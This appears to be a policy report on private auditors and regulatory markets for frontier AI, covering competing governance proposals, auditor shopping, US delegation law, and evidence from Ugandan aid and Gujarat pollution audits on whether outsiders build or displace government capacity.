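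The two proposals give the state different roles. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government decides what counts as safe enough and every company in the market has to comply. Under Ball's, private bodies write the standards, and the commission can license, investigate and delicense them but has no broad rulemaking power. Hadfield and Clark's regulators can fine a company, while Ball's can only withdraw its legal protection. Ball's scheme would also take many misuse cases out of the courts. Lawsuits are a slow and haphazard way to regulate, but they force companies to hand over documents that officials and the public learn from.

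### Private regulator and state compared

The table compares a state with a licensed private regulator.

| | Sovereign state | Private regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Constitution and legislation | Government licence and a contract with the company |
| Power to coerce | Can fine, seize property, close a business and imprison | Can fine under Hadfield and Clark's scheme; can withdraw a certificate under Ball's |
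| Income | Taxes, and fees that the law sets | Mostly fees from the companies it oversees |
| Competition for clients | None at home, although companies can threaten to leave | Companies can switch to another licensed body |
| Territorial reach | Mostly its own territory | Any country that licenses it |
| Duties of fair procedure | Notice, reasons, a hearing and review by a court | Whatever the licence, statute and contract require |
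| Liability | Often immune from claims for damages unless it consents | Open to lawsuits, unless a statute shields it |
| Ability to walk away | Can neglect the work but stays responsible for it | Can drop a client, close or sell itself |

A private regulator's clearest advantage over a state is that it can operate in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition software, each with its own methods. One country licenses all seven, another licenses six, and a third licenses four. A software company picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell, and each country keeps its own rules. Clark and Hadfield describe a similar programme for medical devices, in which regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a manufacturer. Officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors.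 The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which suggests that manufacturers prefer one audit to five. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say whether the programme worked.

A company can lose most on fair procedure when its regulator is private. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process binds governments, but it binds a private body only if the courts treat that body's acts as the government's own. If a Californian agency blocked Larch, Norfield could demand reasons and ask a judge to review them, whereas if a private body refused Larch a certificate, Norfield might have only its contract to rely on. That is tolerable when certificates are optional, but a government that makes them compulsory ought to write a right of appeal into the auditors' licences.

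A private regulator can be sold or lose its key staff, which can leave the public less protected. Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy, tested Anthropic's models for biological risks in 2023 and became part of Deloitte in 2024. Nothing suggests that this did any harm, but a government that had depended on Gryphon would have had no say in the sale. A frontier developer could also buy an auditor or hire away its best staff. States lose staff too, but they still have a duty to protect the public.

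### The shadow of hierarchy

Norfield will take a private regulator more seriously if it expects that refusing to cooperate will bring something worse from the state. Political scientists call this credible threat of state intervention the "shadow of hierarchy", and it makes private regulation work better. For example, a developer might accept voluntary audits because it expects the legislature to pass a stricter compulsory scheme if too few companies sign up.

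Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, ask how much of a state this kind of governance needs. They focus especially on areas of limited statehood, where political institutions are too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules. These places need private governance most because their governments can do so little, but those governments also have the least to threaten anyone with. California can threaten Norfield with the loss of a huge market, but Norfield would hardly notice losing its sales in the island state of 300,000 people.

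Börzel and Risse think other pressures can have some of the same effect. In *Governance Without Government* (2009), an earlier version of the article, they name three: the shadows of anarchy, the market and community. For an AI company, the shadow of anarchy might be the fear that, without any rules, a rival's disaster would turn the public against the whole industry. The shadow of the market is the fear of losing customers, investors or insurance. Ball relies on this one too, because he expects developers who sell to corporate customers to care about their reputations, perhaps more than about an ordinary fine. The shadow of community comes from people whose good opinion matters to the company, such as the engineers it wants to hire.

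The market could help the island a lot. If Norfield needs a certificate to sell Larch in California, the island gets a tested model without threatening anyone. But the tests will cover the dangers that Californians worry about, and they could easily miss a fault that appears only when Larch runs a small power grid.

Later work by the same scholars is more specific about what else is needed. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, argues that statehood involves more than the threat of imposing rules, so a substitute for the threat may not be enough. Börzel and Risse, in *Effective Governance Under Anarchy*, conclude that places with weak states can still have good governance if the institutions are fair and suited to their purpose, people accept those who govern, and citizens trust one another. Risse and Stollenwerk (2018) recommend that foreign powers and international organisations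 focus less on building states and more on helping to build governance, meaning services and rule-making by whoever can provide them.

On that view, the island should get Larch tested and stop worrying about who employs the testers. This seems right for the island, but it is harder to apply to California or Britain, which could build much more capacity of their own. Research on areas of limited statehood is also only indirect evidence about how a frontier developer would behave towards a private auditor.

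Ball's scheme also relies on a threat from the state, in this case through the courts. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that a developer will opt in only if it fears lawsuits even after taking reasonable care. Clearer and fairer liability law would reduce that fear and make the developer less willing to accept an audit, so the scheme gives its supporters a reason to leave bad law alone. Leicht also doubts that the threat of damages would restrain people who believe their next model will transform the world before any case comes to trial. He adds that a private body of this kind has no legal power to stop a dangerous release.

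The last of these objections is the most serious, because a certificate does not constrain a company that chooses to go without one. The point about bad law is somewhat overstated. Even a clear and fair liability rule would cost developers money, so they would still value protection from it. But for private governance to work, the state needs a way to intervene that companies believe it will use, and they are unlikely to believe this if the state has nobody who can tell when intervention is justified.

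### The case for competition

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to make private regulators cheaper and more inventive without making them laxer. Companies would compare regulators on cost and efficiency. Regulators couldn't compete by offering weaker protection, because each would have to achieve the government's required outcome to keep its licence. This works if the government notices when a regulator falls short. If it doesn't, the easiest way for a regulator to lower its price is to audit less thoroughly.

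*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the problem with game theory. A private regulator can invest in good tests, which lose it one unit of money per client, or do poor tests, which break even and detect nothing. Companies see which it has chosen and then decide whether to take safety precautions. In the model, regulators choose poor tests if no one intervenes.

Suppose the government tries to fix this by paying every regulator three units per client. The good one now makes two units and the poor one makes three, so poor tests still pay better. The government could instead pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches, but a good regulator scares its clients into behaving safely, so it has nobody to catch and earns nothing from the bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying each regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct it should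 have caught. The good regulator then keeps its two units, while the poor one loses its payment whenever the government discovers its clients' unsafe conduct.

The scheme that works in the model depends on a government that can find what a private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues make this point and describe regulatory markets as a complement to government capacity. The model describes incentives but gives little indication of how large the effects would be. It also assumes that companies can see how hard a regulator works and that the government can force them to hire one, which California can't yet do.

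Real competition between regulators may also be hard to create. In England and Wales, a 2007 law set up a public board to approve and oversee the bodies that regulate lawyers. This is close to a regulatory market, and Clark and Hadfield count it among their more hopeful precedents. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators changed much less. Most regulators oversaw one professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer who wanted to switch regulators would have had to retrain. The regulators therefore had little reason to improve their methods.

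Frontier AI would have the opposite problem, because developers could easily switch auditors and auditors would have few clients. If three auditors shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left, so it would think very carefully before failing Larch. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition might fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

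### Shopping for an auditor

Even honest and careful auditors can produce bad results if a developer may try several and report only the result it likes. Suppose each auditor fails an unsafe model 80% of the time. If Norfield takes an unsafe version of Larch to one auditor, it has a 20% chance of a pass. Now suppose it may try three auditors, whose errors are independent, and show the government only a pass. All three would catch the problem 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so Norfield would get at least one pass 48.8% of the time. To bring this back down to 20%, each auditor would have to catch almost 93% of unsafe models.

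Shopping for auditors also makes a pass less informative. If these auditors pass a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, a safe model is four times as likely to pass a single audit. With three tries, the safe model passes 99.2% of the time and the unsafe one 48.8%, so the safe model is only about twice as likely to pass.

The auditors' errors might not be independent. If all three ran the same test, they would mostly miss the same faults, so Norfield would gain less from extra tries and the country would gain less from having three auditors. A simple remedy is to make developers disclose every audit they commission, including any they abandon. Officials would then see two failures and a pass, and would have to work out whether the third auditor was right or careless, or whether Norfield had fixed the fault in the meantime.

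Credit ratings show what can happen without such safeguards. According to Clark and Hadfield, investors originally paid the agencies that rate bonds. In the 1930s the US government began to use the ratings in its rules, for instance by forbidding banks to buy low-rated bonds. In the 1970s the agencies started to charge the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer now needed a good rating to sell to banks and pension funds, and it could choose which agency gave it. By 2008 many securities based on risky home loans had the top rating, AAA, and some whole classes of them fell to junk status almost overnight.

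The credit rating agencies had official recognition but hardly any supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began to designate approved agencies in 1973 and shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. A 2006 statute gave the SEC more oversight powers but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. The SEC couldn't easily punish an agency by withdrawing its approval, because so many financial rules depended on the ratings. The two biggest agencies dominated the market, so the case is a poor test of open competition. But Clark and Hadfield cite a discouraging finding that Standard & Poor's, after errors damaged its reputation, recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its rivals. They conclude that a regulatory market needs well-funded public oversight, limits on market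 share, and a government that can realistically carry out its threats.

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI, argued in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026) that AI auditors would meet the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and price, since "anything else is bad business". The punishment for a bad audit may come a decade later and be too small to matter. He cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who were fined $745,000. He also thinks some customers would be happy with a lax auditor, because they would get more capable models and other people would bear much of the risk.

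One reply is that the government can review and revoke licences. Ball's proposal makes this threat unusually strong, because if the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. But the penalty becomes harder to use as a body grows. If one body certified four of the six leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, and the commission would come under great pressure to find another solution. The SEC had much the same difficulty with the credit rating agencies.

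Officials could instead assign an auditor to each developer, as California's experts suggest the state consider. This would stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors, and it would also end shopping for auditors if nobody could ask for a second one. Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. He is right that it would end competition for developers' business, but the state could make auditors compete for its approval instead, by giving more assignments to those who find faults that others miss. The state would then have to know which auditors those are. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence that assignment helps, because assignment was part of a package of changes that made pollution auditors more truthful.

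Pooling fees would be a smaller change. All developers would pay into one fund, which would pay auditors at fixed rates, so no auditor would depend on a client for payment. But an auditor would still want Norfield to choose it again the next year, so pooling fees is unlikely to do much unless someone other than Norfield chooses the auditor.

### American limits on private power

American constitutional law limits how much government power Congress can give to a private body. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 statute had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it let some companies regulate their own competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court accepted a revised scheme in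 which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved or rejected them. Since then, private bodies have been able to help a federal agency if the agency supervises them and makes the decisions.

The Court applied this rule again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate with the help of a private company, which estimates how much money the fund will need. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, finding that the company advises the FCC, which makes the decision.

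Horse racing raises the harder question of whether a private body can also enforce rules. A 2020 federal law created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private organisation that drafts national rules on doping and safety, investigates violations and imposes penalties, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled the law unconstitutional because the FTC had too little power over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules, and two other appeals courts sided with the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the rule-making but held that the Authority had too much independent power to enforce the rules. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings on the amended law and told the courts to reconsider them in the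 light of *Consumers' Research*, which left the question of private enforcement open.

A federal version of Hadfield and Clark's scheme would raise this question, because its private regulators could fine companies. Congress could reduce the risk by having the private regulator recommend a fine and an agency impose it. Ball's scheme is safer, since nobody has to join and the main penalty is the loss of a benefit. *Carter Coal* would threaten a scheme that let established developers write binding rules for newcomers more than one that used independent auditors. The doctrine does less to ensure good supervision, because courts ask mainly whether an agency has the legal authority to overrule a private body. An agency with that authority but no engineers might satisfy them while approving everything the auditors sent it.

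The federal rule against delegating legislative power comes from the part of the Constitution that gives that power to Congress, so it doesn't stop states such as California or Illinois from relying on private auditors. Two other limits do apply to states. The Fourteenth Amendment requires them to respect due process, and in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928) the Supreme Court applied that requirement to strike down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people. State constitutions also limit delegation. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), California's supreme court held that the legislature may delegate once it has settled the fundamental policy and provided safeguards against abuse.

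SB 813 is probably safe under both, because no company has to hire an IVO and a court can disregard the audit. California's November recommendations would make testing compulsory but leave the decisions to officials, which should also help. If the state instead let an IVO's failing grade block Larch without an official's review, Norfield would have a much better case.

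## How could an outside enforcer strengthen or weaken a government's own capacity?

An outside enforcer tends to strengthen a government if its findings are useless until officials act on them, because officials then have a reason to get better at acting on them. It tends to weaken a government if it can do the officials' work without them, or if it hires away the few people who know how to do that work. Both can happen at once in the same agency. Researchers have measured the hiring problem well in one setting, village health care in Uganda. The evidence for the other mechanisms is thinner, and much of it is arguments from people who study government contracting or foreign aid.

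### How an outsider can build capacity

Officials can learn by supervising. Suppose the agency in the Larch example must approve the auditor's test plan, and one of its staff asks why the plan has only twenty attempts. The auditor admits that a model with a true break-in rate of 10%, twice the limit, would break in at most once in twenty attempts about 39% of the time. Next year she asks for a hundred attempts, and a few audits later she can spot a weak plan without help. But she needed enough knowledge and time to ask the first question. Brookings' *Leviathan by Proxy and the Big Lobotomy* argues that the US government should get much better at overseeing its contracts and learning from them, and that the staff responsible for holding contractors to account lack the capacity to do it.

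An outside enforcer can also train people who later work for the government. An auditor uses fees from developers to hire graduates and teach them to test models, and some of them eventually prefer a government job. The agency that hires them then doesn't have to train them itself. This only works if the agency has a vacancy and can make an acceptable offer. People already move in both directions between AI evaluators and governments, so the net flow matters more than the number who join the government.

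If the auditor gives the agency its test software and raw results along with its report, the agency can repeat the test on the next model and compare the results. *AI Model Registries* (2024) goes further, arguing that governments should build their registries in-house. A registry is an official list of AI models with information that developers must file about them. The paper reasons that the work would train technical staff, keep the people who monitor AI close to those who write policy, and leave infrastructure the government could reuse. It concedes that outsourcing would be quicker and cheaper, but argues that it would delay and reduce the government's technical capacity. The paper offers no measurements to support this. A contract that gave the agency the software and the data might capture part of the benefit, but only if someone at the agency ran the software.

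An outside enforcer's findings can create political demand for a regulator. If an auditor reported that three of the six leading developers had failed a test, legislators would ask which official could stop them, and might fund an agency if they learned that nobody could. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, presents a game-theoretic model in which activists boycott a company partly to make public regulation more likely, and the company regulates itself to prevent it. Norfield might likewise anticipate regulation after a bad report and fix just enough to keep the legislature from acting.

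Finally, an outsider can refuse to work unless the government provides a counterpart. An international body might agree to test Larch for the island state only if one of the state's two officials attends the tests and writes the national decision. The Ugandan AIDS organisation TASO did something similar with its Mini-TASO Project, which helped government health workers and hospitals provide better HIV/AIDS care themselves. *Are service-delivery NGOs building state capacity in the global South?* found that the project had a constructive effect on four aspects of state capacity.

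Such a condition can backfire if the outsider's work crowds out the official's other duties. Terry (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, summarises research by Maria Nagawa on central government officials in Uganda, who often work on donor-funded projects alongside their regular jobs. An extra $10,000 a year in allowances made an official 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project. Officials who got the project they preferred worked harder on it and spent less time on core government work. Having more say over a project made it more attractive to them but did not make them work harder. Nearly half of the officials also reported that aid projects increased inequality among colleagues. The island's official could therefore attend AI tests diligently but fall behind on data protection work.

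### How an outsider can weaken capacity

An outside enforcer can weaken a government's capacity most directly by recruiting its experts. An auditor that charges developers high fees can pay more than a civil service salary scale allows. If an agency's best tester leaves to join the auditor, her former colleagues lose someone they could learn from, and the agency needs the auditor more. The Niskanen Center's *You Can't Contract Out the Compass* argues that outsourcing at higher rates of pay has had this effect across many American government functions. It cites Mark Lowenthal, a former assistant director of the CIA, who told Congress in 2011 that the agency had its least experienced analytical staff since 1947.

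The damage may be worse if many outsiders recruit from the same small pool. In *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, Knack and Rahman model a donor that hires government administrators to run its projects. A donor that runs most of a country's projects suffers when the civil service gets worse, so it hires fewer administrators than a donor with a small share would. In data for 1982 to 2001, bureaucratic quality declined more in countries with more fragmented aid. This is only a correlation, and donors may have fragmented their aid because a government was already failing. But it suggests that five small AI auditors might hire more staff away from an agency than one large auditor would, because each would bear little of the harm.

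An auditor can also keep information that an agency needs in order to learn. Norfield's engineers may tell an auditor in confidence exactly how a safeguard failed, while the agency gets only a two-page summary. After five years and 200 failures, the auditor would have a detailed record that the agency lacks. *Private antitrust enforcement revisited* models a related problem in competition law, where companies harmed by a rival's illegal conduct often hold evidence that the authorities need. It concludes that if these companies can sue for themselves, they may be less willing to give the authorities their evidence, since either a private or a public case would stop the violation.

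A government agency can lose the ability to judge an auditor's work even if its staff stay. Once the auditor does the testing, the agency's engineers spend their time on invoices and contract renewals, and after a few years none of them has tested a current model. They might then approve a careless report because it looks like a careful one. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, in Communications of the ACM, draws on experience with American state agencies to argue that governments need enough skill to deal with suppliers as peers and avoid being naive buyers. Brookings' *Hoping for the best with IT outsourcing* also argues that outsourcing works only if the government's own employees are skilled enough.

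According to *Who's on first?*, the Government Accountability Office found that US agencies often rely on contractors to run computer systems and frequently fail to oversee those systems adequately. This doesn't show that outsourcing made the agencies worse at supervision, since they may have outsourced the work because they already lacked the skill.

An outsider may also weaken the pressure to fund an agency. If every developer has an auditor, a legislator with a tight budget can reasonably ask why the state needs testers too. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested a similar idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less keen on stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had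 joined. In a 2017 version of the paper, the effect appeared only when nearly all companies had joined. Companies may adopt such programmes to signal that they are solving the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019).

The White House accord, which six leading developers signed, looks like a programme that would have this effect. But the experiments were about companies that restrained themselves. An independent auditor might reassure people more, or alarm them if it found a problem. The experiments also measured what people wanted the government to do and did not track any agency's budget.

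A government agency can become dependent on an outside auditor if it closes its own laboratory, adopts the auditor's file format as the official one, and leaves the auditor's staff as the only people who understand past results. If the auditor then triples its price, the agency will probably pay, because rebuilding its own capacity would take years. Schooner and Greenspahn (2008), in *Too Dependent on Contractors?*, describe a trend towards "hollow government" in the United States, where federal spending on contracts nearly doubled within six years. They blame failed implementation more than the decision to outsource. If they are right, a contract that required the auditor to hand over its data and train a successor could prevent some of the dependence.

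### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the same outside enforcer can shrink one agency and enlarge another.

The government chooses its own capacity, *g*, between 0 and 1, and the outsider's effort is *e*. Capacity costs 5*g*². Doubling it quadruples the total cost because each additional expert is harder to find. *Q* is the share of violations that the government or the outsider deals with, and the government values it at 6*Q*. The government picks the *g* that maximizes 6*Q* − 5*g*².

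Suppose first that either party can catch a violation alone. Then *Q* = *g* + *e* − *ge*, where the last term avoids double-counting violations that both would catch. Extra capacity helps only with violations that the outsider would miss, so its marginal benefit is 6(1 − *e*), while its marginal cost is 10*g*. The government chooses the capacity at which the two are equal, *g* = 0.6(1 − *e*). With no outsider, it chooses 0.6 and *Q* is 0.60. When the outsider's effort rises to 0.5, the government cuts its capacity to 0.3, and *Q* rises only to 0.65.

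If the government had kept its capacity at 0.6, *Q* would have reached 0.80, so the cut cancelled three-quarters of the improvement the outsider could have made. The cut was still sensible from the government's point of view, because it now spends 0.45 on capacity instead of 1.80 and enforcement is slightly better. A government can therefore reduce its own capacity without being lazy or corrupt.

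Now suppose that findings matter only when the government acts on them, so that *Q* = *g*(0.5 + *e*). The 0.5 stands for what officials can find themselves. More outside effort makes each official more useful, so the government's best choice of capacity becomes *g* = 0.6(0.5 + *e*). When *e* rises from 0 to 0.5, the government doubles its capacity from 0.3 to 0.6, and *Q* rises from 0.15 to 0.60.

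The table shows what remains when the outsider leaves.

| | Either party can catch a violation alone | Findings need government action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outsider | *g* = 0.6, *Q* = 0.60 | *g* = 0.3, *Q* = 0.15 |
| With the outsider (*e* = 0.5) | *g* = 0.3, *Q* = 0.65 | *g* = 0.6, *Q* = 0.60 |
| Just after it leaves | *g* = 0.3, *Q* = 0.30 | *g* = 0.6, *Q* = 0.30 |
| After the government adjusts | *g* = 0.6, *Q* = 0.60 | *g* = 0.3, *Q* = 0.15 |

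Enforcement drops to 0.30 in both cases just after the outsider leaves. That is half the government's level before the outsider came in the left-hand column, and twice that level in the right-hand column. A drop in enforcement after an outsider leaves therefore doesn't prove that the outsider weakened the government.

Even if the government in the left-hand column knew that the outsider had a one-in-five chance of being absent when needed, it would raise its own capacity only from 0.3 to 0.36.

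The last row assumes that capacity costs the same as before, but it may cost more or less. If the government's experts had scattered and the cost had doubled to 10*g*², the government in the left-hand column would stay at 0.3 permanently. If officials in the right-hand column had learned enough from the outsider to cut the cost to 3*g*², they would settle at 0.5 instead of falling back to 0.3. Only such changes in cost have lasting effects in the model, which is why training and recruitment matter so much.

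American environmental law, which lets private parties sue polluters, offers a rough comparison with the model. The theoretical paper *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007) found that a regulator uses its full power when the expected penalty from private suits is low and relies more on them as that penalty rises. The empirical paper *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that private suits led public agencies to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. The fall in sanctions fits the left-hand column, since a private suit can punish a polluter without an official's help. Agencies may have monitored more because they learned from the suits where to look. An outside enforcer can evidently build capacity at one step of enforcement while displacing government effort at another.

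### The aid organisation that hired Uganda's health workers

Few studies can show what a government's capacity would have been without an outsider. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) can, because a large international aid organisation chose at random which villages to enter. The study is about basic health care, not enforcement, but it isolates the recruitment mechanism unusually well.

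Uganda's government had tried to place volunteer health workers in every rural village about a year earlier. The volunteers visited homes with young children or pregnant women, gave advice and handed out basic medicines. Of the 127 villages in the study, 73 had a government worker in May 2010 and 54 had none, because the government had failed to recruit or keep one. In June 2010 the aid organisation entered 66 of the villages. Its workers did much the same job but also sold household goods such as soap on commission, which earned them about $19 a month, while the government's volunteers earned nothing. The researchers compared the villages again in December 2012.

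The organisation recruited about one worker in every village it entered. Where the government already had a worker, the organisation hired that person about half the time, and the number of government workers fell by 0.47 per village. Households in these villages became 25 percentage points less likely to get care from a government worker and 26 points more likely to get it from the organisation's worker. Many of the households the organisation's worker served already had care, so the share that got care from anyone fell by 14 points.

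In villages with no government worker, the organisation displaced no health worker, and the share of households with care rose by 31 percentage points. But the probability that the local school had opened at least once in the past week fell by about 5 percentage points, from 89%. The researchers suspect that the organisation gave some teachers part-time work, but they had no data on teachers.

Deserranno and colleagues also split the results by whom the organisation hired.

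| Type of village | Change in households with care from any health worker | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government worker beforehand | Up 33 percentage points | Down 84 |
| Government worker, whom the organisation hired | Down 24 points | Up 64 |
| Government worker, and the organisation hired someone else | Up 7 points (possibly chance) | Down 39 |

Only the first row compares randomly chosen groups. The organisation didn't choose whom to hire at random, and the villages where it hired the government's worker were smaller, so Deserranno and colleagues treat the other two rows as descriptive. The estimates adjust for village size and other differences, but unmeasured differences could explain part of the gap.

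Other surveys suggest why care got worse when the same person changed employer. Government volunteers in similar places spent about ten hours a week on health care. The organisation's workers worked about thirteen hours a week, but spent only an estimated three to five of them on free health services, because they earned their money by selling goods. An AI auditor could have a similar effect if it hired an official who used to look for dangers and had her seek contracts from developers instead.

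The government didn't replace the workers it lost. Local health facilities had too few staff to track who had left, and higher levels of government didn't know where their health workers were. A richer agency with a decent personnel office would probably recover better. *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the organisation often hired the government's worker where skilled labour was scarce, but where skilled labour was more plentiful it hired a second person and complemented the government's care. People who can test frontier models are scarce almost everywhere, and auditors can often outbid governments for them, so the first, discouraging result seems more relevant to AI. No one knows how large the effect would be, since officials with salaries and careers are in a very different position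 from village volunteers.

The organisation later entered the remaining villages, which ended the comparison. The study therefore does not show whether the supply of health workers eventually grew, or what would have happened if the organisation had left.

### How to tell building from displacement

A government that wanted to know which way its own outsiders were pushing could look for the following signs.

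| What to observe | Sign of building | Sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of staff | Experienced testers join the agency and stay | Officials join the outsider, and novices or nobody replace them |
| A report with a deliberate error in it | Officials find the error themselves | Officials approve the report or ask the auditor what to think |
| A repeat of an old test | The agency can run it with its own people and files | The agency needs the outsider's software, data or staff |
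| The agency's other duties | Officials do them at least as well as before | Officials neglect them while the outsider's project thrives |
| Budget debates | Legislators cite findings as a reason to fund officials | Legislators cite the outsider as a reason to cut them |
| Performance after the outsider leaves | Better than if the outsider had never come | Worse than if the outsider had never come |

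The table omits the number of completed audits because that number would rise whether the enforcer strengthened or weakened the government's own capacity. The same is true of most figures about the success of a joint project. Terry's account of Uganda shows why the table includes the government's other duties, since an evaluation that looked only at the donors' projects would have recorded an improvement.

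Each of these signs needs to be compared with what would have happened without the outsider. The best way to do this is to introduce outsiders at different times in otherwise similar places, ideally at random, as in the Ugandan villages. There are too few AI agencies for a proper experiment, but a country could bring in auditors for cyberattack tests a year before bringing them in for biosecurity tests, and compare how its two teams of officials developed. Two teams would provide only weak evidence, but a large difference between them would be worth investigating.

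How well a government enforces the rules after the outsider leaves is the most convincing test of the outsider's effect, but also the hardest to interpret, because outsiders rarely leave at random. One might leave because officials have learned to do the job, which makes its effect look better than it was, or because a hostile government has expelled it and is also dismantling its own agencies, which makes its effect look worse. Politics of this kind makes the result hard to interpret in Guatemala after its UN-backed commission left in 2019. The timing of the measurement also matters. In the model, enforcement just after the exit is the same whether the outsider built capacity or displaced it, and a few years later the built capacity may have disappeared or the displaced capacity recovered.

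An agency could check its own capacity before an outside auditor leaves by running one test in ten without the auditor, on a model that the auditor also tests separately, and comparing the results every year. If the agency's tests started to miss faults that the auditor found, it would have some warning while the auditor was still there to help.

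## What happened when governments relied on private inspectors?

Private inspectors were often unreliable when nobody checked their work, but they gave governments much more accurate information when someone independent repeated some of their checks. It is harder to tell whether governments became more capable, because most researchers measured pollution, tax revenue or the quality of accounts, and few asked what officials had learned. The best experiment concerns pollution audits in India. The clearest example of an agency that lost control of work it had delegated comes from American aviation.

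### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants in one of India's most industrial states. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's own inspections were failing and made the dirtier plants hire private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that look fairly strict. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the board. Each audit team needed degrees in relevant sciences and new certification every two years, and an audit firm had to give up a client after three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that broke the limits.

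Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. Some auditors evidently saved money by skipping some measurements. Board officials considered the reports so unreliable that they hardly reviewed them. The plants' owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up, but they lost.

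The researchers and the board tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 of the plants at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
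- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with a suspicious 73% at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

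The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come just from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of their particle readings as just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

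The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was less polluted. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limits. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest auditing therefore changed behaviour mainly where officials were already willing to punish violations. This resembles the version of the model in which an outsider's findings have no effect until the government acts on them.

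The new scheme seems to have been worth the cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

The Gujarat trial is some of the best evidence for California's idea of assigning auditors to AI developers, but it tested all four changes together, so it can't show that assignment would work alone. It might well not, because an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the tests, or skip the work if the fee is too low. The pollution that auditors reported jumped just as the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus probably helped too. This evidence is weaker, since the researchers didn't choose at random who would get the bonus.

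The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time the college staff might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

It is uncertain how much the board's own capacity grew. The researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, and at the end of the first year they gave the board only summary figures on accuracy, which were not detailed enough for it to act against particular plants. But the board adopted random assignment in 2015, and in 2019 it launched a permit market for particle pollution in Surat that relies on continuous monitoring of factory chimneys. The board had become much more ambitious since 2008, when it hardly reviewed its audit reports, but this was probably due at least as much to a decade of work with economists as to anything it learned from private auditors.

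### What Gujarat's own inspectors knew

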